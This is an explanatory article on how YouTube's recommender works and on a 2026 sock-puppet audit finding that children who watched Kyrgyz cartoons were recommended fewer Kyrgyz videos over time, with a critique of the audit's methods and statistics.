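# Why video recommenders may show viewers less of what they have chosen: the personalisation paradox

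## What is the personalisation paradox, and how does a video platform choose what to show?

A recommender is the software that chooses which videos a platform such as YouTube shows to each viewer. It uses records of what people have watched, and most viewers expect that watching a lot of cooking videos will bring them more. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, reported the opposite for one small category, Kyrgyz-language videos. Kyrgyzstan is a former Soviet republic where Russian is an official language alongside Kyrgyz. The audit used programs that posed as children and watched a series of Kyrgyz-language cartoons. As these simulated children continued browsing, YouTube recommended fewer Kyrgyz videos to them than to simulated newcomers who had watched nothing.

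In the Kyrgyz puzzle, the personalisation paradox is that signalling an interest in a category leads to fewer recommendations from it than giving no signal at all. The phrase more often refers to a trade-off between personalisation and privacy, in which people like services that fit them but dislike giving up the data this requires. YouTube's settings include an example of this trade-off. According to its privacy guidance, viewers lose all homepage recommendations if they have no significant recent watch history and have asked not to get recommendations based on one. Reluctance to share data plays no part in the Kyrgyz puzzle, where the simulated child has shared plenty.

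This is a strict test because it compares the viewer with a new user, meaning someone with no watch history on the platform. If a child watches only Kyrgyz cartoons and a third of the recommendations that follow are in Kyrgyz, the parents may well think that is too few. But it is a paradox only if a new user would have got more than a third.

### From a watch history to a pool of candidates

Following one video helps show where the paradox could arise. For example, a child in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, might have watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons in a phone's browser without signing in. The video to follow is an eleventh cartoon, which the child has not seen.

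YouTube has a record of the ten views even though there is no account. It tells signed-out viewers that it bases their recommendations on the videos they watch on that device. It links their visits with a cookie, a small file that the browser stores and sends back each time. In 2021 Google identified this cookie as VISITOR_INFO1_LIVE and said it expired six months after its last use. The history is therefore tied to the phone, whoever is using it. YouTube also lists searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and survey answers among its main signals, but a child with no account will have supplied few of those.

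In *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, a talk on the platform's newer models, Tandon (2025) estimates that YouTube has about 20 billion videos, too many for any system to score afresh on every visit. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the two models that YouTube used in sequence at the time. The first stage, candidate generation, cuts the catalogue to a few hundred videos that might suit the viewer. The second, ranking, scores those and puts them in order. In lecture slides on the paper, also titled *deep neural networks for youtube recommendations*, del Río (2016) explains that the first model treats every video as a separate class and predicts which one a given user will watch at a given moment.

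These older systems give each user and each video a position in a many-dimensional space (an embedding) and fetch the videos nearest to the user. Training on viewing logs tends to place two videos close together when the same people watch both, a pattern known as co-viewing. If this first stage does not fetch the eleventh cartoon, the ranking model never scores it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

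Google has since added a different kind of candidate generation, built on Gemini, its family of large language models. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model, in production on several parts of YouTube, that generates the identifier of the video it recommends one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence. This method, called generative retrieval, needs no nearest-neighbour search.

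The system needs each video to have an ID made of tokens, which Google calls a Semantic ID. Software first condenses the video's title, description, transcript, sound and frames into a single vector. It finds the closest entry in a fixed list of standard vectors, records that entry's number, and subtracts the entry from the original vector. It then repeats this on the remainder with a second list, then a third, and so on. *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Heldt and colleagues, 2026) tests a YouTube set-up with eight rounds and 2,048 possible entries in each, so each video's ID is eight numbers long. The early numbers capture the coarsest features, so two volleyball videos can share the start of their IDs and differ only towards the end, whereas conventional ID numbers are arbitrary.

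The encoder trained by He and colleagues also learned to give similar IDs to videos that occur together in people's viewing. When they left this out of the training in a simplified test, the model's top ten guesses contained the right video 12.6% of the time, down from 14.4%. It is less clear whether a video's language survives the compression. When asked whether a small object in the picture would survive, Tandon could not say exactly which details do.

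To recommend a video, the model receives a prompt with roughly the user's hundred most recent watches, some features of the user, and the video now on screen. It then uses beam search, which keeps the likeliest partial IDs at each step and extends them, and the finished IDs become candidates. He et al. found that beam search worked better than random decoding but produced less diverse candidates.

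They compared the results with the best of the older retrieval models. One measure was the number of different videos that made up 95% of everything a model got onto the screen. For the new model, that number was 2.6 times as large on long videos and 13.24 times as large on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical clips. This may be good news for small categories, but the measure doesn't take language into account, so a wider range of Russian cartoons would raise it just as much as a wider range of Kyrgyz ones.

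In live tests, He and colleagues added the new model's suggestions to the existing pool rather than replacing the old model. Views rose by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, compared with a baseline in which the older model got the same number of extra places. A viewer's candidates now come from several sources, some of which use no information about that viewer. Tandon described one such source, a table of good follow-ups to each of the most-watched videos, computed in advance with no personal information in the prompt. Another source can be limited to a chosen set of videos. Su and colleagues restricted generative retrieval to about 20 million videos from the previous seven days, and views of videos that recent rose by 5.1%. They mention regional recommendations as another possible restriction.

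Escher and colleagues took the search terms for their Kyrgyz audit from Google Trends in May 2023, well before Google published any of this, so it is uncertain which mix of old and new retrieval their programs encountered.

### Ranking

Suppose the eleventh cartoon has made it into the pool. It now competes with a few hundred other videos for a handful of places. The ranking model scores them on predicted engagement, where engagement means measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares.

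Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the 2016 version's objective from the original paper as "a simple function of expected watch time per impression". An impression is one showing of a video's thumbnail and title. The model learned from impressions that people clicked and ones they passed over, and it weighted each click by how long the person then watched, according to a summary of the paper that shares its title, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). On YouTube's blog in 2021, Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building the system, listed clicks and watch time but also survey responses, shares, likes and dislikes.

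*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the current ranking method on YouTube's watch page, where a video plays, as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. The action here is an ordering of the candidates, and the reward is a formula that stands in for long-term satisfaction. On the order of a hundred signals and combinations of signals could go into that formula. The tutorial *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google has also fed Semantic IDs into a YouTube ranking model, and credits this kind of input with better handling of items that have little history.

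Agents built on Gemini now write some of the reward formula. They propose changes to it and to the model, train the altered versions and test them on live traffic, while engineers supply the first idea and review the results. One reward written by an agent raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%, a small but statistically significant gain. Wang and colleagues print that formula with its terms masked. The ranking therefore changes often, and people studying it from outside can see only part of its objective.

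### Where the recommendation appears

Escher and colleagues collected recommendations from four places: the homepage grid, the sidebar beside a playing video, autoplay (the video that loads by itself when another ends) and search results. YouTube also recommends videos elsewhere, such as in the Shorts feed, but these four places are the ones relevant to the Kyrgyz result.

YouTube relies on different signals in different places. The homepage depends primarily on watch history, while the main signal for the next video is the one already playing. A search starts from the words typed, although Tandon says YouTube's recommendation work also covers personalised search results. The same ten cartoons might therefore change a child's homepage a good deal and the sidebar hardly at all. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) reports a similar pattern, in which neither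 building up a history of unwanted videos nor trying to remove it had much effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. A difference between two viewers' recommendations is hard to interpret if one viewer was looking at the homepage and the other at a sidebar.

The platform logs whatever the child clicks or ignores. The PLUM model alone trains on about 250 million examples a day. This creates a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape viewing and that viewing becomes the data for later recommendations. The system can show the items it already predicts will do best (exploitation), or show items to learn whether a viewer likes them, at the risk of wasting the slot (exploration).

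### What an audit from outside can observe

Researchers without access to the system can still experiment on it through a sock-puppet audit, in which programs pose as users and record what the platform recommends. *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2023) breaks the method into steps. The researchers first give each puppet a persona, a simulated interest, by having it watch a chosen set of videos. The puppet then opens a starting video and follows the recommendations, recording them as it goes. Finally, the researchers test whether puppets with different personas received different recommendations.

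The main advantage of this method is that it can isolate the effect of watch history. If two puppets differ only in what they have watched, and YouTube consistently recommends different videos to them, then the watch history made the difference. Keeping everything else the same takes some care, because new uploads change what is available from hour to hour, servers in different regions may give different results, and YouTube may be testing a new feature on only one puppet. Chandio and colleagues ran paired puppets within seconds of each other, from one location, with at least eight identical runs for each setting they tested. They also warn that many auditors use cookies alone, because accounts are expensive to create in bulk, and assume that YouTube treats a signed-out browser like a signed-in user. The Kyrgyz audit also used cookies alone, which suits children without accounts better than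 those with them.

A puppet also doesn't choose videos the way a child does. In the Kyrgyz audit, it browsed at random after its ten videos, while a real child picks the thumbnail that appeals, and that choice affects what the platform shows next.

The larger limit is that an auditor cannot tell what inside the system caused a result. Suppose the eleventh cartoon never appears among the recommendations that the puppet records. Candidate generation may have missed it, it may have reached the pool but ranked just too low to be seen, or some rule may have removed it along the way. The auditor's data would look the same in each case. An engineer at YouTube could tell these causes apart by changing one component and comparing the results on live traffic, as Wang and colleagues do routinely, but an auditor can change only what the puppet does. Escher and colleagues therefore leave the mechanism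 to future work, and suggest examining the proportion of videos available in each language and measures of popularity.

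## What did the audit of Kyrgyz-language YouTube find, and how much does it show?

The audit grew out of complaints from parents. Before building any sock puppets, team members spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, sitting in on meals, homework and screen time. The families had 46 children, aged nine months to 16 years. Many of the children spoke only Russian, even when adults addressed them in Kyrgyz. Parents and teachers named YouTube as one of the main causes.

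The fieldworkers' observations fitted the complaint. They noted the language of 74 videos that children watched. Seventy were in Russian, one was in English and three had only instrumental music. The children quoted Russian bloggers and sang their songs away from the screen. One family blocked the most popular Russian bloggers, hoping that YouTube would suggest Kyrgyz videos instead, but reported that the children now watched almost everything in English.

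Still, 70 Russian videos out of 74 is weak evidence about YouTube, because the children may have wanted Russian. In *Raising Little Russians*, a thesis on language in one urban Kyrgyz family, McDermott (2019) describes Russian as Bishkek's lingua franca despite efforts by policymakers and activists to promote Kyrgyz. Escher and colleagues, whose team includes McDermott, add that some middle-class parents speak mostly Russian to their children. A child raised that way will search in Russian and click on Russian thumbnails without any steering by YouTube. The parents wanted to know whether YouTube was also steering children toward Russian, and to test that, the team needed viewers with no preferences of their own.

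### Three experiments and 10,741 videos

The children in the fieldwork found videos by opening the homepage, searching, or tapping on suggestions while browsing. The audit, accepted at the 2026 CSCW conference on cooperative work and social computing, has one experiment for each of these methods. Every puppet was a Firefox browser with Kyrgyz set as its preferred language, running on a machine in Kyrgyzstan over a public network connection. The team used each puppet only once so that no history carried over into the next run.

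The puppets made 26,016 observations of 10,741 different videos. Student assistants at a university in Bishkek, all proficient in Russian, Kyrgyz and English, watched the videos and labelled the language of each by hand. Software could not do this because the public models that recognised Kyrgyz worked only on text, and a video's title can mislead, since YouTube automatically translates the titles of popular English videos into Russian. Two assistants judged each video independently, and a third settled any disagreement. Agreement before tie-breaking was high, at 0.86 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The labels are probably the most reliable part of the audit.

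How the assistants labelled each video's language affects the later results. They could tick one or more of Kyrgyz, Russian, English, "other" and "no spoken or written language". Written words counted as well as speech, so a nearly silent cartoon could enter the data as an English video. One disagreement that the team reviewed was about a *Tom and Jerry* cartoon in which nobody speaks but an English title card appears briefly.

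### What a newcomer sees

The first experiment measured the baseline for the paradox. The team simultaneously ran 232 puppets in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, a village 200 kilometres to the southeast. Each opened the YouTube homepage with no history and recorded the top six recommendations. In the 2009 census, 23.2% of people in Bishkek gave Russian as their native language, against 0.06% in the region around Kochkor.

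Escher and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as changes in share. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. Suppose 40% of a viewer's recommendations are in Kyrgyz, so the odds of a Kyrgyz video are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. With an odds ratio of 0.33, those odds fall by about two-thirds to 0.22, which corresponds to a share of about 18%. The share therefore falls by a little more than half, not by two-thirds.

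In Bishkek, Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common on the newcomer's homepage (odds ratio 0.998, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.15). Both were well ahead of English (odds ratio 1.91) and of all other languages combined (1.55). In Kochkor, Russian was slightly more common than Kyrgyz (1.15), a difference on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Neither language's share differed significantly between the village and the capital.

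Escher and colleagues take the Kochkor result as a sign that YouTube does not reflect the local language, and suggest that this may explain stories of village children who start speaking Russian unprompted. The result would also fit a system that shows new users the same mix of videos across the whole country. Either way, a family in Kochkor, where hardly anyone speaks Russian at home, gets the same homepage as a family in the capital.

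The Bishkek homepage matters more for the paradox, and it is a generous baseline. Kyrgyz has a small fraction of the speakers that Russian has, yet a newcomer sees as much Kyrgyz as Russian. The reported ratios allow a rough estimate of the Kyrgyz share. Every video should carry at least one of the five labels, so the five shares must add up to at least 100%. Kyrgyz would therefore have had a share of about 30% if hardly any of the videos were wordless, or about a quarter if a fifth of them were. Videos with two languages would push both estimates up.

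### Searching in two languages

For the second experiment, the team collected popular YouTube searches in Kyrgyzstan from Google Trends. They kept 59 terms that appeared only under children's interests and 85 that appeared only in the general list, and dropped 17 that appeared in both. To check Google's sorting, they looked for the 59 child terms in the families' own searches and device histories, and found 35. They then searched YouTube for each term as originally typed, in Russian translation and in Kyrgyz translation, and recorded the top ten results of each of the 432 searches.

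As originally typed, the child terms returned mostly Russian videos, while the adult terms returned a mix of languages. That is unsurprising, since 71.1% of the child terms were in Russian, against 30.6% of the adult terms. The translations corrected for this by making the numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz searches equal, but the gap remained. Compared with adult terms, child terms had 1.51 times the odds of returning a Russian video and 0.12 times the odds of returning a Kyrgyz one. In the earlier example, an odds ratio of 0.12 would reduce a 40% share to about 7%.

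The team see this as support for parents who believed that their children were getting more Russian than they were themselves. But at least part of the gap may come from the subjects of the search terms, which differed between the child and adult lists even though translation had made their language the same. The full lists, in an appendix, show that the child terms include "Russian fairy tales", Baba Yaga and several versions of *Masha and the Bear*, a Russian cartoon. The adult terms include "Kyrgyz film", "movie in Kyrgyz", "songs in Kyrgyz" and "karaoke in Kyrgyz". A search for songs in Kyrgyz will probably return them, whichever language it is typed in, while a search in Kyrgyz for a Russian cartoon will probably return the cartoon in Russian unless there is a dubbed version.

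The team also compared search terms by spelling, since Kyrgyz and Russian share most of their alphabet. Of the 144 terms, 52 are spelled the same in both languages, such as the Cyrillic for TikTok, Harry Potter and Minecraft. Searches with words that exist only in Kyrgyz returned more Kyrgyz videos than anything else, so YouTube's search does respond to the language when the spelling identifies it. For the 52 ambiguous terms, the odds of a Russian result were 4.81 times those of a Kyrgyz one (confidence interval 3.53 to 6.56), even though the browser's language setting and the connection in Bishkek both pointed to Kyrgyz or were at least consistent with it.

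Some of the 52 search terms also point to one language even though their spelling doesn't. They include Vlad A4, a blogger who makes his videos in Russian, and the Soviet wartime song *Katyusha*, both of which should return Russian results. The list also contains some Kyrgyz personal names, which should favour Kyrgyz results, so it isn't clear how much the 4.81 figure would change if the team had kept only neutral terms. The results for Harry Potter and Minecraft are harder to explain by the choice of terms, and in those searches a Kyrgyz-speaking child loses out without having asked for anything Russian.

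None of this tests the paradox, because a search is an explicit request and these puppets had no watch history. The team picked the videos for the third experiment from the search results, because Kyrgyzstan is not a supported region for YouTube Kids or for the interface that supplies YouTube data to outside programs.

### Ten cartoons and eight clicks

The third experiment used four personas: a Kyrgyz child, a Russian child, a Kyrgyz adult and a Russian adult. For the Kyrgyz child, the team took the top ten Kyrgyz-language videos from the child searches, and built the other three lists in the same way. Each puppet watched its ten videos in random order, for about five minutes each or to the end if shorter. Escher and colleagues consider this an unusually strong signal. The children they had observed didn't sit through a fixed series of videos, and an earlier audit had found strong personalisation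 after only three videos.

The puppet then browsed for eight steps. At each step it either picked a recommendation or went back to the homepage, and it recorded the top six recommendations it saw. After discarding any run in which a video disappeared from YouTube before the assistants could label it, the team analysed 47 runs for the Kyrgyz child, 41 for the Russian child, 47 for the Kyrgyz adult and 45 for the Russian adult.

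At the first step, the ten cartoons seemed to have worked, because the Kyrgyz-child puppets received more Kyrgyz videos than videos with any other label. The Kyrgyz share then fell. By the eighth step, English videos had 1.75 times the odds of Kyrgyz videos, and wordless videos had 1.60 times.

The estimate of the fall's size comes from a second batch of 36 puppets with the same persona, which the team ran to compare a child's own device with one shared with a parent. In that batch, the odds of a Kyrgyz recommendation at the eighth step were 0.33 times the odds at the first (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53).

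These figures can be converted into estimated shares because the width of a confidence interval depends on both the share and the number of observations. With six recommendations per puppet at each step, the published intervals imply that Kyrgyz videos fell from about 35% to about 15% of recommendations in the second batch. In the first batch they also ended at about 15%, with English videos at about 23% and wordless videos at about 22%.

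As most people would expect, Russian-child puppets received mainly Russian videos at all eight steps, and Kyrgyz-adult puppets received mainly Kyrgyz ones. These results rule out the explanations that YouTube cannot keep recommending Kyrgyz to a viewer who has watched it, or that it cannot keep a child's recommendations in the language of the cartoons the child has watched. Recommendations failed to stay mainly in the language watched only for the puppets that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos.

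### Did the children really get less than newcomers?

The claim that gives the paradox its name is a single sentence in the results that refers back to the homepage experiment. Escher and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference.

The claim is probably right as a comparison of numbers. The Kyrgyz share of about 15% at the end of the walk is lower than any plausible figure for the newcomer's homepage, where Kyrgyz had at least a quarter of the recommendations. But the homepage figure comes from a page that a puppet opened once, while the 15% comes from the end of a browsing session that mixed homepages with the suggestions around individual videos. Some of the gap may therefore come from the kinds of pages the puppets were on.

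The more serious problem is that, after the ten cartoons, the puppet went on choosing videos without regard to language. If about 35% of the first recommendations were in Kyrgyz, roughly two out of three random picks would have landed on videos that weren't. YouTube could not distinguish these random clicks from a viewer's real choices. By the eighth step, the puppet had watched ten Kyrgyz cartoons and then opened several videos that mostly weren't in Kyrgyz. A recommender that gave weight to the latest clicks would have been working as intended if it moved away from Kyrgyz. The team do not report how long a puppet stayed on each video it picked, so it is hard to judge how strong these later signals were.

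The fairest comparison available is at the first step, before the random picks had built up. Kyrgyz was then ahead of every other label for the children who had watched cartoons, but only level with Russian for newcomers. This shows little sign of a paradox, and if anything, the cartoons had helped. The deficit appears later, during the walk, and the audit included no newcomers who made the same walk.

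Sending 47 puppets with no history through the same eight steps would have shown whether the cartoons reduced the child's Kyrgyz recommendations. If the Kyrgyz share for these puppets had also fallen to about 15%, the cartoons would have made no lasting difference, and there would be no paradox. If it had fallen to 5%, the cartoons would have protected the child's Kyrgyz recommendations, though not very well. If it had stayed at 25% or 30%, the cartoons would have reduced those recommendations, as the paradox describes. This group would have required no new methods and about as many runs as any one persona.

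The Kyrgyz-adult persona partly fills the gap. Those puppets also clicked through recommendations at random, regardless of language, yet their recommendations stayed in Kyrgyz, so random clicking can't be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it. If the adult puppets started with a much higher share of Kyrgyz recommendations than the child puppets, most of their random clicks would have reinforced the interest in Kyrgyz that the child puppets' clicks diluted.

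The adult list may have been the stronger signal, because it came from searches such as "Kyrgyz film" and "songs in Kyrgyz", which lead to videos made in Kyrgyzstan for people who want Kyrgyz. The child list came from searches such as *Frozen*, Winnie the Pooh and *Masha and the Bear*, where a Kyrgyz result is quite likely to be a dubbed foreign video. The team mention coming across Soviet cartoons with Kyrgyz voice-overs. This is still a guess, because they print all their search terms but not the videos they chose. If it is right, the two personas differed in more than age, since the adult would have expressed an interest in Kyrgyz culture and the child in cartoons that happened to be in Kyrgyz.

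Every Kyrgyz-child puppet also watched the same ten videos. Running 47 of these puppets gives a good measurement of what YouTube recommends after that playlist, but not after a different one. Ten episodes of a Kyrgyz folk-tale series, for example, might have kept the recommendations in Kyrgyz to the end. Giving each puppet a different ten videos from a longer list would have made the results depend less on any one playlist, with little extra work.

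The team say they used a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard of proof when a study makes many comparisons, since a few will look significant by luck. But the p-values they give for English and wordless videos overtaking Kyrgyz ones, 0.0105 and 0.0340, match what the odds ratios and confidence intervals produce without any correction. Five labels make ten possible pairs at each step, so correcting for ten comparisons would raise the p-values to about 0.11 and 0.34. Neither would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

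The printed formulas also have no term for the individual puppet, so six recommendations on one screen count as six independent observations. YouTube chose them together for the same viewer, so they aren't independent, and the intervals probably understate the true uncertainty. The evidence for the fall in Kyrgyz recommendations is strong enough to hold despite both problems. Its p-value in the second batch was below 0.001, and both batches ended at about the same level. The evidence that Kyrgyz dropped below English and wordless videos is much weaker.

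The puppets also differed from real children in how they watched. They used a desktop browser, while the families used phones, tablets and smart televisions, often with several children watching together and even toddlers pointing at the thumbnails. Escher and colleagues defend their use of puppets without accounts by citing an earlier audit in which setting a user's age in the account had no significant effect on recommendations, but age is only one of the things YouTube can learn from an account. They also give no dates for the crawls, which could have taken place at any time between the collection of the search terms and May 2025, when they submitted the manuscript.

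These differences could have biased the results in either direction. A child who loves Kyrgyz cartoons would pick more of them than a puppet clicking at random, and might keep the recommendations in Kyrgyz for longer. But the children in the fieldwork mostly preferred Russian, so their clicks could have moved the recommendations away from Kyrgyz faster than the puppets' did.

### What replaced the Kyrgyz videos

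Escher and colleagues present their findings as evidence of colonial influence. In their account, the Russian Empire conquered the region, the Soviet Union made Russian a school subject and a condition of advancement, and YouTube now reproduces the same ranking of languages, although it has no connection with the empire. They acknowledge that calling Russian rule colonial is controversial in Kyrgyzstan, where many people remember the Soviet period as one of modernisation. Readers can accept the measurements without accepting this interpretation.

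The measurements support the emphasis on Russian better in some places than in others. Russian was prominent in the searches and on the homepage in Kochkor, and it remained the main language recommended to the Russian-child puppets throughout. In the experiment behind the paradox, the team report that the labels English and "no spoken or written language" overtook Kyrgyz, but they don't report this for Russian. They write in their discussion that children will meet more Russian than Kyrgyz content even after strongly signalling a preference for Kyrgyz, but the comparisons in the text don't establish this for children browsing after ten Kyrgyz cartoons.

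Some of the videos counted as English may have contained little English, because the labelling rule could count a cartoon with an English title card and no dialogue. If there were many of those, a good part of what displaced the Kyrgyz cartoons was nearly wordless video that can be sold to small children anywhere. This makes little difference to a parent who wants the child to hear Kyrgyz, but it matters a lot for identifying the cause. A system that favoured Russian for viewers in Central Asia should have produced a rise in Russian. A shift towards English and wordless cartoons looks more like a shift towards whatever young children watch worldwide. The family that blocked the Russian bloggers had the same experience on a small scale.

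The team wanted to know whether Kyrgyz creators were making the Russian-language videos, so the assistants also recorded the apparent ethnicity of the people in the videos. Ethnically Kyrgyz people appeared in 2.7% of the 4,424 Russian-language videos, and the team concluded that Kyrgyz creators mostly weren't making them. Across all 10,741 videos in the audit, ethnically Kyrgyz people appeared in 1,378, or about 13%, and in nine out of ten of those they were speaking Kyrgyz.

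### Is there enough to recommend?

The obvious objection is that YouTube has few children's videos in Kyrgyz and many in Russian and English, so any recommender would run low on Kyrgyz videos and recommend Russian and English ones instead. Escher and colleagues give two replies.

Parents in the fieldwork often named Balastan, a state-sponsored television channel, and UNICEF Kyrgyzstan as sources of Kyrgyz-language videos for children. Together they had posted more than 1,300 hours of video, which would take a child watching an hour a day over three and a half years to finish. The full supply is larger, because such institutional channels supplied only 20% of the Kyrgyz-language children's videos that the puppet accounts came across. D Billions, a children's group from Bishkek whose main channel was the 35th most viewed on YouTube, has a separate Kyrgyz-language channel with over 600 videos.

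YouTube had not run out of Kyrgyz cartoons, since the archive held 1,300 hours of them and the puppets had watched only ten cartoons. But a recommender can show few videos from a category even when many remain. It fills six places from an enormous catalogue, and a video has to score higher than the alternatives to get one. If there are a hundred Russian or English cartoons for every Kyrgyz one, the best few of the hundred may well score higher than the Kyrgyz one, however many hours the archive holds. We also can't tell from the count how many of those hours children want to watch, or whether the cartoons resemble the ones the puppets had seen.

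The team's second reply is that if recommendations followed supply, English should have dominated, since it is the most common language of uploads to YouTube. They cite a page on a personal website for that ranking, though the ranking itself is uncontroversial. The argument answers only a very simple version of the objection, in which YouTube recommends videos in proportion to everything uploaded. Candidate generation makes that version implausible. A recommender that takes any account of location or viewing habits draws on what people in and around Kyrgyzstan watch, and Russian may easily outweigh English there. In the browsing experiment, English also finished ahead of Kyrgyz, as the supply explanation predicts.

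The audit contains better evidence against the supply explanation than either of these replies. On the newcomer's homepage in Bishkek, Kyrgyz videos were as common as Russian ones and much more common than English ones. Supply alone could not have produced that order, so something in the system was already showing Kyrgyz more than its supply would predict. The Kyrgyz-adult puppets' feed then stayed mainly Kyrgyz for eight steps. Supply could still explain the children's result if, relative to what is available in Russian and English, Kyrgyz has plenty of films and songs for adults but few cartoons. The 1,300 hours can't settle this because the team did not count the adult videos or the Russian and English cartoons.

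Someone could measure the supply directly. *One Platform, Four Languages* does something similar for English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian, using language-detection software to sort a large random sample of YouTube videos and comparing the upload dates, popularity, length and categories of the videos in each language. This would be harder for Kyrgyz because a random sample of the whole platform would contain very few Kyrgyz videos. The audit team also found no software that could recognise spoken Kyrgyz, and had to pay students nine cents a video to do it instead.

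The team tried to repeat the audit in Algeria, Haiti and Ukraine, which might have helped to separate language from supply. In Algeria, YouTube most often recommended recitations of surahs, the chapters of the Quran. The team had expected French, the former colonial language, to take the place that Russian had in Kyrgyzstan. They decided that they could not interpret the result without knowing more about what Algerians use YouTube for and what worries them about it. They report no results for Haiti or Ukraine.

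## Why might a recommender fail to see that a viewer has chosen a language?

To a parent, ten Kyrgyz cartoons in a row look like a choice of language, but a recommender that works from viewing records has only ten video identifiers and a record of what else those videos' viewers watched. A platform can add a language label to every video, and YouTube may well do so, but the label changes the recommendations only as far as it helps to predict the next view. Whether the recommender detects a choice of Kyrgyz therefore depends a good deal on what other viewers of those cartoons watched.

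### Counting who watched what

In 2010 YouTube's method was close to plain counting. *RecSys 2010* (2010), a blog post about a poster that YouTube's engineers presented at that year's conference on recommender systems, describes the method. For any two videos, the system counted the users who had viewed both within a short period, such as 24 hours. It adjusted the count for each video's popularity and stored a list of the videos most closely related to each one. To recommend videos to a viewer, it started from a set of seed videos and their lists.

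Google's description of a later demonstration, *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, uses a slightly different count, the number of people who watched one video right after another. It explains that both videos need a fairly large audience, because the system can identify them as related only after many users have watched them in sequence. A Kyrgyz cartoon with 300 views might share forty viewers with an episode of *Masha and the Bear* but only two with another Kyrgyz cartoon, too few to be good evidence that the two Kyrgyz cartoons are related.

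*Up Next*, another Google paper, treats co-viewing as the standard basis for suggesting videos and proposes adding each video's topic. That should help a recommender follow one fairy tale with another, but a fairy tale has the same topic whether it is in Kyrgyz or Russian.

### From counts to positions

The embeddings that replaced these tables are lists of numbers, one for each video and one for each viewer. To score a video for a viewer, the system multiplies each number in the video's list by the number in the same position in the viewer's list, then adds up the results to get the dot product. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023) point out in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* that most recommenders, including complex neural ones, still end with this step because software can search through dot products quickly.

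An invented example shows how a recommender can give a video's language less weight than its appeal to children. In this example, each video's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, has only two numbers. The first measures how strongly the video belongs with children's viewing, and the second how strongly it belongs with Kyrgyz viewing. (Real embeddings often have hundreds of numbers, and nobody labels them.) A Kyrgyz cartoon is at (3, 1). YouTube's 2016 model averaged the embeddings of the videos a person had watched, according to the summary *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*. If we ignore the model's later layers, a child who has watched ten such cartoons is also at (3, 1).

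Another Kyrgyz cartoon then scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A hit Russian cartoon is at (4, −1), because training has given it a larger first number for being watched by so many children. It scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11, so it ranks higher, although the child has watched only Kyrgyz cartoons. If the language numbers were 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, the Kyrgyz cartoon would score 13 and the Russian one 8. Training makes those numbers large only if Kyrgyz and Russian videos have separate audiences.

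### One cartoon, two signals

A Kyrgyz cartoon carries two signals, "Kyrgyz" and "for children", and a model trained to predict the next view gives more weight to whichever predicts it better. This could produce the paradox. Suppose, again with invented figures, that of 100 views that follow a Kyrgyz cartoon, 60 are Russian cartoons, 25 are Kyrgyz cartoons and 15 are wordless ones. "For children" fits all 100, and "Kyrgyz" fits 25. Suppose also that the country's list of popular videos, which YouTube shows to newcomers, is 45% Kyrgyz, mostly because adults watch Kyrgyz songs and films. If YouTube recommends videos in proportion to the views it predicts, 25% of the videos recommended to the child who watched Kyrgyz cartoons are Kyrgyz, compared with 45% for the newcomer.

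The model in this example is right about the child. Among children who watch Russian cartoons, perhaps 2% of the next views are Kyrgyz, so the ten cartoons raised the estimate for this child from 2% to 25%. That is still lower than the newcomer's 45%, because the newcomer's estimate is based on what adults watch. A cruder model might miss the language altogether, treat the child like any other young viewer in the country, and recommend 3% Kyrgyz. An auditor would see a paradox with either model, but only the cruder one has failed to detect the child's choice.

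The 2010 system's adjustment for popularity would change the result. Suppose Russian cartoons make up 20% of all views in the country, wordless cartoons 10% and Kyrgyz cartoons 2%. Russian cartoons are then three times as common after a Kyrgyz cartoon as they are in general, while Kyrgyz cartoons are twelve and a half times as common, so ranking by that ratio puts Kyrgyz cartoons first. YouTube's later models dropped this comparison and predict the next watch directly, and He and colleagues train their generative model on the videos that people went on to click. A model with that goal ranks Russian cartoons above Kyrgyz ones, because they make up 60% of views after a Kyrgyz cartoon and Kyrgyz cartoons make up 25%.

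### Could a large model miss a language?

An embedding can represent only a limited number of patterns. In the extreme case described by Ohsaka and Togashi, each user and each video has a single number, and the only possible rankings are the popularity list and its reverse. They prove that when each has *d* numbers, *n* videos can produce at most *n* to the power min(*K*, 2*d*) different rankings of length *K*. The Kyrgyz audit recorded six videos from each screen, and for a list of that length the bound no longer restricts the number of rankings once *d* reaches 3. The theorem alone therefore gives little reason to think that YouTube's models use too few numbers for each user and video.

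In their experiments, they trained a widely used model on film ratings and on song data, with embeddings of 64 to 4,096 numbers. The models with small embeddings recommended much more popular items, though for films the recommendations were least popular at 512 numbers. Some models were almost equally accurate but differed a lot in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended, so an engineer who checked only accuracy could easily choose one that recommended less of it.

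How long a model trains may matter too. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) applies a theorem about matrix factorisation, the simplest embedding method. According to the theorem, the model learns each pattern in the data along an S-shaped curve, and it learns strong patterns first. If one pattern is ten times as strong as another, and both start at a hundredth of the weaker one's final strength, the stronger one reaches half its final strength in about 15% of the time the weaker one needs. In Kyrgyzstan, "for children" is presumably a strong pattern and "children who watch in Kyrgyz" a weak one. A model that stops training early could learn most of the first and little of the second.

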